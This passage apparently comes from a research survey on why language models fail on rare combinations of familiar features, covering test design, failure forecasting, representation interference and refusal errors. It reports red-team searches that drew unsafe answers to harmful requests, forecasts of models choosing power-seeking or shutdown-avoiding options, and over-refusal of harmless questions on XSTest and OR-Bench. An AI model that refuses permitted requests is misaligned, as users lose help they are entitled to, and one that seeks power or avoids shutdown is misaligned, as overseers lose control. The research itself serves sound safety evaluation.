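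A test that picks each feature's value uniformly at random would include more unusual requests than drivers actually make. In the earlier example of eight features with five values each, an ordinary request has about 3.2 features set to something other than their usual value, while a request in this test has 6.4 on average. The test is informative about unusual requests, but it would overstate how often an ordinary user meets a failure.

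*DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (2026) reports on a contest between tools for testing a car assistant. The results show how much a measured failure rate depends on the testing method. The failure rate was 57% with one tool and 43% with another. The tool with the lowest rate found the most failures, 898.

The judge adds further uncertainty. Sorokin and colleagues had ten people at BMW rate 30 pairs of questions and answers, and compared the majority view with the judge's. The judge's F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases, was 0.71, where 1 is perfect. For example, a judge would get this score if it flagged 100 answers, 71 of them correctly, and missed another 29 that it should have flagged. Such errors could roughly cancel out in a random sample. A search makes the problem worse because it favours requests with low scores, whether or not the judge is right. This affects the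 score for wording more than the comparison of places.

Some of the requests were also invalid. Two experts reviewed 50 generated requests and on average judged 93.5% of them valid. If the other 6.5% all counted as failures, they would account for 6.5 of GPT-5-Chat's 24 percentage points, and possibly more if the search was more likely to select invalid requests.

Sorokin and colleagues did not test each feature separately, which is the biggest limitation of their work for studying rare combinations. Some failures may come from a single feature, such as missing words, so the 24–39% range does not measure a composition gap.

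The same paper also tested language models on harmful requests with eight features. The search produced unsafe answers on 27% of tests for GPT-5-Chat and 80% for Mistral 7B. The four-way method found roughly as many failures as random sampling, so covering small groups of values gave little advantage here.

Reports from users avoid the bias of a search but have other problems. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), participants reported failures in 12.0% of their single-prompt conversations with language models and 30.0% of those with follow-ups, or about 23% overall. People often write again because the first answer was wrong, so the higher rate for follow-ups does not mean that longer conversations cause failures. The figures also do not separate unusual requests from ordinary ones.

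### Requests that pass every separate test

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested changes both separately and in combination. It gave vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures and changed the pictures and questions in ways that preserved the right answer. It used five kinds of change to the picture, such as blur, and five to the question, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. This gave 40 separate changes and 400 combinations of one picture change with one question change.

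In one example, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when the picture was slightly blurred, and again when the question had a few wrong characters. With both changes at once, it answered "Brown".

Wan and Wang kept only the questions that a model answered correctly both in their original form and with each of 40 changes made on its own. They then looked for combinations of those changes that made the model fail.

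| | Questions kept | Combined tests failed | Questions with at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 550 | 0.300% | 21.27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 0.514% | 28.70% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 0.417% | 25.84% |
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 1.048% | 61.38% |

The last two columns describe the same failures. For Qwen2.5-VL, 0.514% of 400 combinations is an average of about two failures per question, but most questions had none and the affected ones had about seven each. Two or more failures occurred in 21.85% of questions, compared with the 4.57% expected if every combination had been equally risky. An average over all tests can therefore look excellent even when some users' questions are much less safe than others.

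The failures do not seem to be just noise. When Wan and Wang reran the requests that the Qwen models had failed, about 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable requests that had succeeded now failed. They also reviewed a sample of 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57 (80.3%).

This is good evidence that a model can handle each change alone and still fail when the two are combined. It does not prove that the changes interact, because each may simply add its own difficulty. A blurred picture may leave a model barely able to answer, and a misspelt question may then be enough to make it fail. The models were also small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may be quite different for larger ones.

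#### Which tests find the failures

Wan and Wang had results for every combination, so they could compare ways of choosing just 25 to test. The figures are the percentage of vulnerable questions for which the chosen tests included at least one failure.

| Choice of 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.18 | 43.71 |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64) | 52.65 | 57.05 |
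| Strongest changes first | 65.16 | 67.65 |
| Order learned from other models' failures | 80.00 | 80.20 |

Pairwise coverage did better than chance but worse than starting with the strongest changes. The arrays described each combination by four features: the kind and strength of the picture change, and the kind and strength of the question change. They included each pair of kinds only once, at one of 16 possible pairs of strengths. Many failures depended on all four features, so pairwise coverage missed them.

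The number of interacting factors also depends on how the tester divides a request into features. If "blur at strength 1" counts as one value of one feature, every failure in this experiment involves only two features, but pairwise coverage would then take all 400 tests. The assumption that a few factors cause most failures is therefore useful only if testers choose features that match what affects the model.

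The last row of the table is more encouraging because it shows that the models tended to fail on the same combinations, so a developer could use old results to choose tests for a new model. But testing only the strongest changes would miss some failures. Among questions that passed all the separate tests and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, Qwen2.5-VL still failed on at least one weaker combination for 14.06%, and Qwen3-VL for 11.43%.

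#### Predicting larger combinations from pairs

In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tried to predict accuracy when three or four changes occur together, using only tests with one or two changes. If changes act independently, the predicted accuracy is the product of the accuracies for each change alone, as in the baseline for two-part tasks. If the accuracy for a pair differs from this product, the changes interact, and the prediction must account for the interaction.

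If each of three changes can be left out or applied at one of five strengths, there are 216 possible tests. Of these, 91 involve at most two changes and 125 involve all three. Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the results of the 91 and used it to predict the rest. They did this for four image models and one text classifier, which judged whether two questions had the same meaning. On average across the tests, the predicted accuracy was within seven percentage points of the actual accuracy, with 60–80% less computing.

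These results give some support to the assumption that small groups of factors explain most of what happens, even though Wan and Wang's covering arrays missed many failures. Arif and colleagues predicted a model's average accuracy over a dataset, whereas Wan and Wang looked for the particular questions a model fails on. A prediction error of a few percentage points is acceptable for an average of 80%, but it is larger than the entire failure rate in Wan and Wang's combined tests.

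Arif and colleagues did not test a generative language model. They acknowledge that the predictions can be wrong if three changes interact in a way that does not appear with any two of them, and they recommend running a few tests with three changes where a tester suspects such an interaction.

### From failure rate to exposure

A very low failure rate can still produce failures regularly if there are enough requests. If each request fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in n requests is

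1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a model fails on one in 10,000 unusual requests.

| Unusual requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% |

If a model fails on one in 10,000 unusual requests, a developer who tests 1,000 of them will most likely see no failures. But if a service using the model receives a million requests a day and 1% of them are unusual, it has a 63.2% chance of at least one failure on the first day and a 99.9% chance within a week. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

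Some real requests are more likely to fail than others. Suppose one request in 50,000 always fails and the others never do. A random test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the problem, but the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 requests is about 86%. The formula still works for random requests if p is the true average failure rate.

### Forecasting the worst request

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that each request will lead to unwanted behaviour, which gives more information from a small test than recording only whether it did. Requests with a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a bad answer will probably both look safe after a single try, but the difference between those probabilities helps to show how quickly the risk rises among the worst requests.

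The probability comes either from sampling many answers to the same request or directly from the probabilities that the model gives to a particular answer. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier request. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the share S of requests above a high score follows a simple rule:

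log S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of n requests should be near the score that a share of 1/n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives

ψ = −(log n + b) / a

Since a is negative, the forecast score rises with the number of requests. Suppose the riskiest request in every hundred has about a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, and the riskiest in every thousand has a one-in-10,000 chance. The line through these two points gives the other values.

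| Number of requests | Chance of a bad answer to the riskiest |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 464 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60 |

Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies the exponent by two thirds. None of the first 1,000 requests would have looked dangerous in an ordinary test.

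The forecasts can also give the chance of at least one bad answer when the risks differ. This replaces the single p in the earlier formula with a separate value for each request:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

#### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using models from the Claude 3 and 3.5 families and their base versions. They generated 100,000 requests per substance to compare forecasts from small samples with results from much larger ones. In 72% of cases, the forecast for the riskiest request was within a factor of ten of the real value. The figure was 86% when they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000.

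The remaining forecasts could be far off. The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, although most of the probabilities were so small that the absolute errors were below 0.02. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

They also tested a case with no attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, for assistants with different fields of work and personalities. They then forecast how likely the model was, under the riskiest prompt, to choose an option such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. This test is closer to the problem of rare combinations, because an unusual pairing of field and personality could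 bring out behaviour that most prompts do not. A model's choice between two written options may still differ from what it would do in a real task.

#### What the forecasts assume

The main assumption is that test requests come from the same mix as later ones. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of requests but not in their kind, and they note that users may use models in new ways and attackers may adapt. A forecast could therefore be wrong if a rare combination becomes common.

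The method also assumes that risk rises smoothly from the worst requests in the test to the worst in use. If a small test misses a rare group of failing combinations, the ten highest scores come from other requests. The forecast may still be good if the missed group follows the same trend as those requests, but if it fails for a separate reason, researchers couldn't tell from the ten scores. Some researchers try to predict such failures from a model's internal representations instead.

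A search like that of Sorokin and colleagues can find an isolated group of failures, but it does not show how often users will run into them. Jones and colleagues point out that searches can also turn up behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice, and can miss failures by looking in the wrong place. Developers could search for combinations that fail, then count how often similar ones occur in a large sample of real requests. This would estimate how often users encounter such failures without relying on a small random test happening to include them.

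## Missing exposure or interfering representations, and whether failures can be forecast

A model may fail on a rare combination of familiar features because its training text never combined them (missing exposure), or because the features are stored in overlapping directions and disrupt each other when the model must use both at once (interference). If missing exposure causes most failures, forecasting them requires knowledge of the training data, which outsiders rarely have, but if interference causes most of them, developers could predict which combinations will fail by examining the model's internal representations, before anyone writes a test.

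### Two-step questions from memory

"In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" is a good test question because researchers can check separately whether a model knows who directed the film and when that person was born. They usually make the model answer without writing anything first, since writing down the director's name would split the problem into two ordinary questions.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, asked DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models questions that required combining facts, with reasoning switched off. They used only questions for which the model knew every separate fact. The models still got 37–64% right when they had to combine two facts, and at most 12% with four or more.

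The same models did far better when the prompt contained the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every person and thing an invented name and added 16 other chains of facts as decoys. The models combined two facts correctly every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. No training text could have contained these facts, so the models can combine facts they have never seen together. They have difficulty when they must look up a second fact in memory using a first answer they have not written down.

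Models can still fail when the prompt contains the facts they need. When the prompt listed the links in a network of 50–60 points, the three models nearly always named a point directly linked to a given one, but they named a point exactly two links away only 9–40% of the time.

Even the simpler skill seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test whose prompt gives three people's birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. Models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, mostly scored near the 33.3% expected from guessing. Only the largest transformers showed a first sign of the ability.

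### People who never appear in combined sentences

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled exposure by inventing 100,000 people. Each person had six facts, such as a birthday and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. The researchers divided the people into two groups of 50,000, keeping each person in the same group as their friend and enemy, and trained small models from scratch on biographies of all 100,000.

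For one group only, they added text that joined two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". They then fine-tuned the models on questions covering three quarters of this exposed group. They tested the models on the remaining quarter and on the unexposed group, whose members had appeared only in plain biographies.

| Correct answers (%) | Exposed, one fact | Exposed, two facts | Unexposed, one fact | Unexposed, two facts |
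|---|---|---|---|---|
| No joined facts added | 97 | 1 | 97 | 1 |
| Sentences that name the friend | 96 | 2 | 89 | 2 |
| Sentences that do not name the friend | 83 | 54 | 75 | 1 |
| Both kinds, as sentences and as database-style records | 99 | 76 | 82 | 1 |

None of the nine kinds of added text tested raised accuracy on two-step questions about unexposed people above 2%. Forgotten facts don't explain this, because a model trained with no joined facts named the right friend 86% of the time and the right birthday 92% of the time. If the errors were independent, it would have known both facts needed for about 79% of the two-step questions, but it got only about 1% right. Models with 124 million, 354 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

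This is good causal evidence, because the two groups differed only in their exposure. But the exposed group may have succeeded without combining facts. The added text seems to have stated the same combined facts that the test asked about, so a model could have memorised the birthplace of Marcus Halloway's friend as one more fact about Marcus.

Several details support this reading. Sentences that named the friend did not help, presumably because the model could predict the birthplace from the friend's name without working out who the friend was. Accuracy on three-step questions stayed at 1–2% even for exposed people. In the best version, the model answered 76% of all two-step questions but only 60% of those for which it knew both parts, so knowing the parts did not help if the two figures are comparable. Karmim and colleagues themselves suggest that the models learned associations about particular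 people rather than a reusable way to combine facts.

Karmim and colleagues nevertheless call exposure a necessary condition for this kind of answer, and argue that extra parameters cannot replace a missing training signal. Their experiments can't establish that for models hundreds of times larger than the ones they tested. The models that Detkov and colleagues tested got many two-step questions right from memory, either because the facts had appeared together in web text or because the models had learned a more general method. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that happen to appear in the same long document could have the same effect as the sentences they added.

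### Layers that cannot use each other's answers

Even without missing exposure or overlap between features, a model can fail when it must use one recalled fact to look up another. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns separately that Russ's spouse is Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. To say where Russ's spouse was born, the model must produce "Hay" internally and then use it to look up the birthplace. The internal form that "Hay" takes as an answer may not work as the start of another lookup.

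Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, using small models trained from scratch. They created 40,000 facts linking meaningless symbols and trained a model on all of them. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step combinations, but left the same 5% of the facts out of every combination. They then tested it on four kinds of new combinations.

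| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in combinations | Used in combinations | Perfect | 100% |
| Only seen alone | Used in combinations | Improved late in training | 97% |
| Used in combinations | Only seen alone | Near chance | 97% |
| Only seen alone | Only seen alone | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model failed on two-step questions whenever it had seen the second fact only in isolation. Zhang and colleagues found that, for facts learned in isolation, the lower layers looked up the fact and the upper layers only converted the result into output. In a two-step question, the lower layers look up the first fact, so the upper layers must look up the second, which they had never learned to do for these facts.

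The looped model runs the text through the same four layers twice, so the layers that perform the first lookup can also perform the second. It solved most of the combinations that the standard model could not, without extra examples. On questions drawn from a real database of facts, looped models scored 74–79% when only the second fact had never appeared in a combination during training, and 62–66% when neither fact had.

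So exposure is not necessary for every fact, and the amount needed depends on the model's design. The looped model still trained on many combinations, and almost every symbol appeared in some of them through its other facts. The unexposed people in Karmim and colleagues' study appeared in no training combinations. That is a harder test, and no one has shown that a looped model would pass it.

### Unlikely answers

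Earlier research linked success to frequency more broadly. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicts that language models, because they learn by predicting internet text, will do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference. It also predicts a smaller effect from the likelihood of the question.

One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The procedure is the same whatever the message is. According to *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, decoded 92% of messages correctly when the answer was very likely text and 47% when it was very unlikely. It also tended to use more tokens on unlikely answers, but the extra reasoning did not close the accuracy gap.

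A model might also combine the parts of a rare request correctly but then make a mistake when writing the answer, because the right answer is unusual text that resembles something more common. But a text's likelihood doesn't measure how often particular parts occurred together in training, so these results do not show that more examples of a combination would have helped. The figures for o1 are also two years old and a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

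### Combination leakage

The exposure explanation is hard to test on a large commercial model because nobody can confirm that a combination is new to it. CFQ holds combinations back for the test, but this works only if the model was trained solely on the matching training set. A pretrained model's web data may already contain the same combinations. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026) call this problem combination leakage in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*.

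Access to the training data would help but would not settle whether a failure comes from missing exposure. A search for the exact words would miss paraphrases and translations, and Pruthi and colleagues found that models can also benefit from examples that are equivalent to the test but don't look like it.

Leakage makes successes harder to interpret than failures. A model that succeeds may have combined the parts, or it may remember the combination. A failure on a leaked combination is worse than it looks, because the combination was in the training data. Invented names, which Detkov and colleagues used in their prompts, avoid the problem.

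Xu and colleagues propose showing the model every combination and asking for the rule. In their task, each of four letters in a string has two possible values and fixes four cells of a 4 × 4 grid. The model sees all 16 strings with their grids and writes a program that reproduces them. A program that simply lists the examples needs a table with 16 × (4 + 16) = 320 entries. One that handles each letter separately needs 2 × (4 + 16) = 40. The score runs from 0 for the first to 100 for the second:

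score = 100 × (320 − L) / 280

L is the size of the program's table plus 20 for each wrong grid.

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 96 when each letter controlled a row of the grid, 57 when it controlled a square block, 27 when it controlled a column and 1 when it controlled four random cells. For columns, the model's programs got almost every grid right, so the low score came from listing examples instead of treating the letters separately. A test that checked only the answers would not have shown this.

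However, the method replaces one uncertainty with another. Part of the drop may come from the difficulty of writing the code, since a program that prints a grid row by row can express a rule about rows more easily than a rule about columns. A model could also use a rule it describes badly, or describe a rule it fails to use in ordinary requests.

### Superposition and interference

The interference explanation does not depend on knowing the training data. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Features correspond to directions in that space. A space can't have more directions at right angles to one another than it has dimensions, but a model has to represent many more features than that, so their directions overlap. This is called superposition.

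Superposition can work well because only a few features are active at a time. Mathematicians have proved that, without noise and under mild conditions, an ideal decoder can recover a small number of active features exactly, even when their directions are not at right angles. But Lu and colleagues argue that real models are noisy and decode imperfectly, so two active features with similar directions can corrupt each other.

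They measure the risk with a quantity called compositional interference. For a combination C with a set S of relevant features,

CI(C) = max over i in S of (1/|S|) × Σ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i, |S| is the number of features, and the sum runs over every other feature j in the set. The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The formula sums each feature's overlap with the others and takes the largest total, which identifies the feature most at risk.

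Suppose a request combines two features, A and B, and the model measures A's strength by how far its internal state extends in A's direction.

| | 80° apart | 40° apart |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the angle | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Reading for A when only B is present at strength 1 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Compositional interference | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Error in A after correcting for B, if the reading for A is off by 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

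At 80 degrees, B barely affects the reading for A. At 40 degrees, a model that treats any reading above 0.5 as a sign of A would wrongly detect it. An ideal decoder could avoid this mistake by correcting for the overlap. If c is the cosine and r_A and r_B are the two readings, the true strength of A is

(r_A − c × r_B) / (1 − c²)

Without noise, the correction is exact at either angle, so overlap does no harm. In practice there is noise, and dividing by 1 − c² magnifies the resulting error, slightly at 80 degrees and by a factor of about 2.4 at 40 degrees.

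### Adversarial concept search

Lu and colleagues use the measure for what they call adversarial concept search, which looks for combinations likely to make a model fail, without running the model on them. They estimate a direction for each part from inputs that contain it, calculate the interference for every combination, and rank the combinations from most to least interference.

They first tried this on SCAN, the toy language of movement commands, with small transformers trained from scratch. The models saw between 4% and 80% of the distinct training commands, but always 100,000 training examples in total. The table shows the smallest and largest models, whose internal states have 8 and 64 dimensions. A negative correlation means that commands with more interference were more likely to fail.

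| Coverage of commands | Accuracy, 8 dimensions | Correlation | Accuracy, 64 dimensions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16.9% | −0.07 | 79.2% | −0.22 |
| 8% | 46.8% | −0.12 | 95.7% | −0.18 |
| 16% | 76.7% | −0.08 | 98.5% | −0.14 |
| 32% | 95.0% | −0.14 | 99.2% | −0.04 |
| 64% | 94.7% | −0.18 | 99.8% | −0.05 |
| 80% | 96.0% | −0.08 | 99.9% | −0.04 |

The correlations are small, partly because there are few failures to predict when a model fails on very few commands. A fairer measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which shows how well a ranking puts failures first. A random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate, and a perfect one scores 1. At 8% coverage, the 64-dimensional model failed on 4.3% of commands, and the interference ranking scored 0.146, more than three times the random score. The relationship generally held among commands with the same number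 of parts, so the difficulty of longer commands does not fully explain it.

#### Two-step questions

Lu and colleagues then moved to pretrained models and to two-step questions from Khandelwal and Pavlick's study. They kept only questions whose two parts the model could answer. Llama 3.2 3B still failed on 78.4% of them. When they grouped the questions by interference, the correlation between a group's interference and its accuracy was −0.855. (An appendix gives the strength of the same relationship as 0.885, with the groups in reverse order.)

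That number overstates how well the forecast works for individual questions, because averaging over a group hides most of the variation within it. Across individual questions, the correlation was only −0.210. If half the questions had high interference and half had low, accuracy would be roughly 13% on the high-interference half and 30% on the low-interference half. A difference that size helps in deciding what to test, but the result of any one question remains very uncertain.

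The result also depends on a preparatory step. A model's internal states cluster by features such as prompt format, and these clusters affect the angles, so Lu and colleagues subtract each cluster's average before measuring. Without that step the correlation was +0.178, and a tester relying on it would have chosen the wrong questions. The adjustment makes sense because the expected relationship also held within the separate clusters, but anyone applying the method to a new model has to identify the clusters correctly.

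#### Facts in other languages

The same method can predict which facts a model will fail to recall in a language other than English. Lu and colleagues get the direction for a fact from the English question, and they get a set of directions for the language from ordinary text in that language. Forecasting 1,000 facts in ten languages needs 1,000 English questions and ten samples of text, while a full test would need 10,000 translated questions.

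| Model and task | Failure rate (random score) | Score of interference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, two-step questions | 0.784 | 0.873 |
| OLMo 7B, two-step questions | 0.786 | 0.836 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, two-step questions | 0.603 | 0.699 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts in Dutch | 0.219 | 0.419 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, facts in Korean | 0.710 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, facts in Russian | 0.400 | 0.575 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, facts in Chinese | 0.237 | 0.226 |

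For Llama 3.2 3B, the ranking beat the random score in all ten languages. For Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, it did so in 19 of 20 cases, although the advantage for Llama 2 in Japanese was small enough to be due to chance.

Chinese on Qwen was the one case where the ranking did worse than random. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen, which trained on a lot of Chinese text, may store some facts directly in Chinese. It would then not need to combine an English fact with the Chinese language, and the angle between the two would be irrelevant. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result and did not check how Qwen retrieves these facts. If they are right, exposure explains the exception, because Qwen trained on the combination itself and did not need to build it from separate parts.

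### How good the forecasts are

Adversarial concept search can rank combinations for which no test exists, so it could point to an isolated group of failures that a random sample would probably miss. But the method needs some combined examples, since Lu and colleagues used a small development set to choose which layer to measure. It also needs access to a model's internal states, which outsiders do not have for most commercial models.

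The results are less consistent at the top of the ranking, where a tester with little time would start. For OLMo and Qwen on two-step questions, accuracy did not rise steadily within roughly the first 10% of the ranking. Lu and colleagues suggest that very similar features may sometimes reinforce each other, which their formula does not account for.

Forecasts for whole categories are weaker still. Lu and colleagues introduce their method with a hypothetical developer deciding which Russian data to collect, such as data on notable deaths. On facts held back for testing, the correlation between a topic's interference and its accuracy in Russian was −0.07, too weak to guide that decision. The correlation was −0.68 in Ukrainian and statistically significant in five of the ten languages.

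The pretrained models had at most 14 billion parameters, and none reasoned before answering. Larger models have more dimensions, which might reduce interference, but they may also store more features. Lu and colleagues note that interference could build up from step to step in reasoning models. Writing out the steps could also reduce interference by letting a model use one feature at a time. Larger models and reasoning models would need to be tested to find out which effect is larger in each.

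#### Checking the model's working

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, took a different approach. They predict whether a model's answer to a particular input is correct by checking whether the model is using the method that works on familiar inputs. One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Their best-performing method has three steps:

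1. On familiar inputs that the model answers correctly, find the part of its internal state that carries a key intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on a new input and copy that part of its state into runs on several familiar inputs.
3. See how strongly the model now gives the new input's answer in those runs. If it does so whatever the rest of the familiar input contains, predict that the answer is correct.

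Huang and colleagues tested whether failures can be forecast on five tasks, using changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. These changes are close to rare combinations, because prices in lira and questions about price ranges are both ordinary. On unfamiliar inputs, the scores from their best method separated right answers from wrong ones 13.84% better on average than those from earlier methods.

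Huang and colleagues' method could flag a doubtful answer before a user relies on it, but it requires the actual input and an existing explanation of how the model solves the task, which researchers have for only a few tasks. Adversarial concept search could help developers choose tests or collect data before release. Lu and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper in which Chou and colleagues predict a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs from the geometry of its representations of familiar ones.

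### An experiment to separate the causes

A correlation between interference and failure doesn't show that interference is the cause, because missing exposure could cause both. Coverage affects how a model arranges its representations. In the SCAN experiment, models trained on few commands grouped the parts of commands by role, with actions in one region and words such as "twice" in another. With higher coverage, the directions representing these parts spread out more evenly.

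Lu and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They first compared how strongly failure correlated with interference, with how often a command's parts occurred in training, and with how often those parts occurred together. Interference had the strongest correlation in 11 of 13 settings. But the comparison is weak, because commands with more frequent parts were slightly more likely to fail, which is the opposite of what the exposure explanation predicts. This is probably because common words such as "and" occur in the longest commands. It would have been better to compare interference with the number of shared contexts, which Chang and colleagues use to measure how well the data support a combination.

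Their other attempt was more informative. They trained models on identical data with different random starting numbers and kept 75 of them. For each model, they compared how well its own interference ranking and the 74 rankings from the other models predicted its failures. If only the data mattered, a model's own ranking would do no better than the others and would place 38th out of 75 on average, counting from the worst. It placed 42nd on average, and chance would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. A model's own geometry therefore contains some information about its failures that the data alone do not determine. However, the advantage is small, and the result is only a correlation.

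A decisive experiment would change exposure and interference separately. Researchers could invent people and facts, as Karmim and colleagues did, so that they know exactly which combinations a model has seen. During training, they could add a penalty that pushes chosen pairs of directions apart or holds them close together. The two explanations then predict different results in two of the four conditions:

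| | Directions pushed apart | Directions held close |
|---|---|---|
| **Combination never in training** | Success if interference is the cause, failure if missing exposure is | Failure on both |
| **Combination common in training** | Success on both | Failure if interference is the cause, success if missing exposure is |

The lower right cell would also show whether extra examples work by changing the geometry. If they help only when the directions are free to move apart, exposure and interference are two stages of one process. The researchers would need a control in which the penalty moves unrelated directions by the same amount, because a penalty of this kind might help or harm the model in other ways. They would also need to separately test pairs that the model had memorised as single facts, because the model doesn't have to combine features to recall them.

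The looped model is the closest thing to such an experiment so far, because Zhang and colleagues changed how a model handles its facts without adding any combinations. Their change made the linking symbol's representation in the middle layers more similar to its representation near the input, raising the cosine similarity from about 0 in the standard model to 0.81. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' results, which concern overlap between different features rather than between two versions of the same one. But it means pushing directions apart indiscriminately could make combining worse, so the penalty would have to apply only to different features within the same layer.

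## Refusals when harmful and harmless cues are recombined

Whether a request is harmful often depends on how its parts combine. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) compares "How do I blow up a house?", which a model should refuse, with "How do I blow up a balloon?", which it should answer. Refusal can therefore fail on rare combinations, as ordinary abilities do.

Developers teach refusal mainly in post-training, by pairing harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with helpful answers. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a small training set of this kind, with 80 harmful requests, 80 harmless ones and eight short refusals, so each refusal is the right reply to ten different requests. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the training objective as a weighted sum of two losses:

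L = α × L(harmful requests, refusals) + (1 − α) × L(harmless requests, answers)

A higher α makes the model refuse more reliably but puts less weight on being helpful.

Such data doesn't mark which part of a request makes it harmful. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user asking for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as customers. Only the deception is harmful, but a model that learns to refuse this request may also associate refusal with making videos, endorsing products or the words "Can you help me", any of which can become a shortcut.

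*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains how refusal spreads during training. Each step that teaches a model to refuse one request also changes its replies to other requests, especially those it represents in a similar way. The model represents harmful requests similarly to one another, so it learns to refuse many it never trained on. It also represents harmless requests that merely seem harmful similarly to harmful ones, so it starts refusing those too.

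If alarming wording and harmful aims nearly always occur together in training, then training includes few requests that pair alarming wording with a harmless aim or innocuous wording with a harmful one. The typical errors are to refuse the first kind of request and comply with the second.

| | Harmless aim | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary wording** | Common in training, and the model answers | Rare, and the model may answer |
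| **Alarming wording** | Rare, and the model may refuse | Common in training, and the model refuses |

Refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one is called over-refusal.

### XSTest and the size of the problem

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the older benchmark for over-refusal. It has 250 harmless questions in ten groups, each resembling harmful questions in a different way. Some groups use words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?") or figures of speech, while others are about violence in video games or private details of fictional characters. The test also has 200 harmful questions, made by changing a few words of the harmless ones, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

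Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the 250 harmless questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It did worst where the context made an alarming phrase safe, fully refusing 24 of 25 such questions and partly refusing the other. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it could not give advice on killing anyone, "whether in a video game or in real life". The context therefore affected the reply but did not prevent the refusal. Without the system prompt, full refusals across all 250 questions fell to 14% and partial refusals to 15.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%, mostly questions about fictional characters. Röttger and colleagues attributed the errors to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words.

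*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often 21 open-weight models refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. It used the XSTest and OR-Bench benchmarks. OR-Bench has about 80,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones and a smaller set of harmful requests. Another language model judged the replies.

| Share of requests (%) | Harmless but refused, OR-Bench | Unsafe reply to a harmful request, OR-Bench | Harmless but refused, XSTest |
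|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 | 4.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 | 0.00 |
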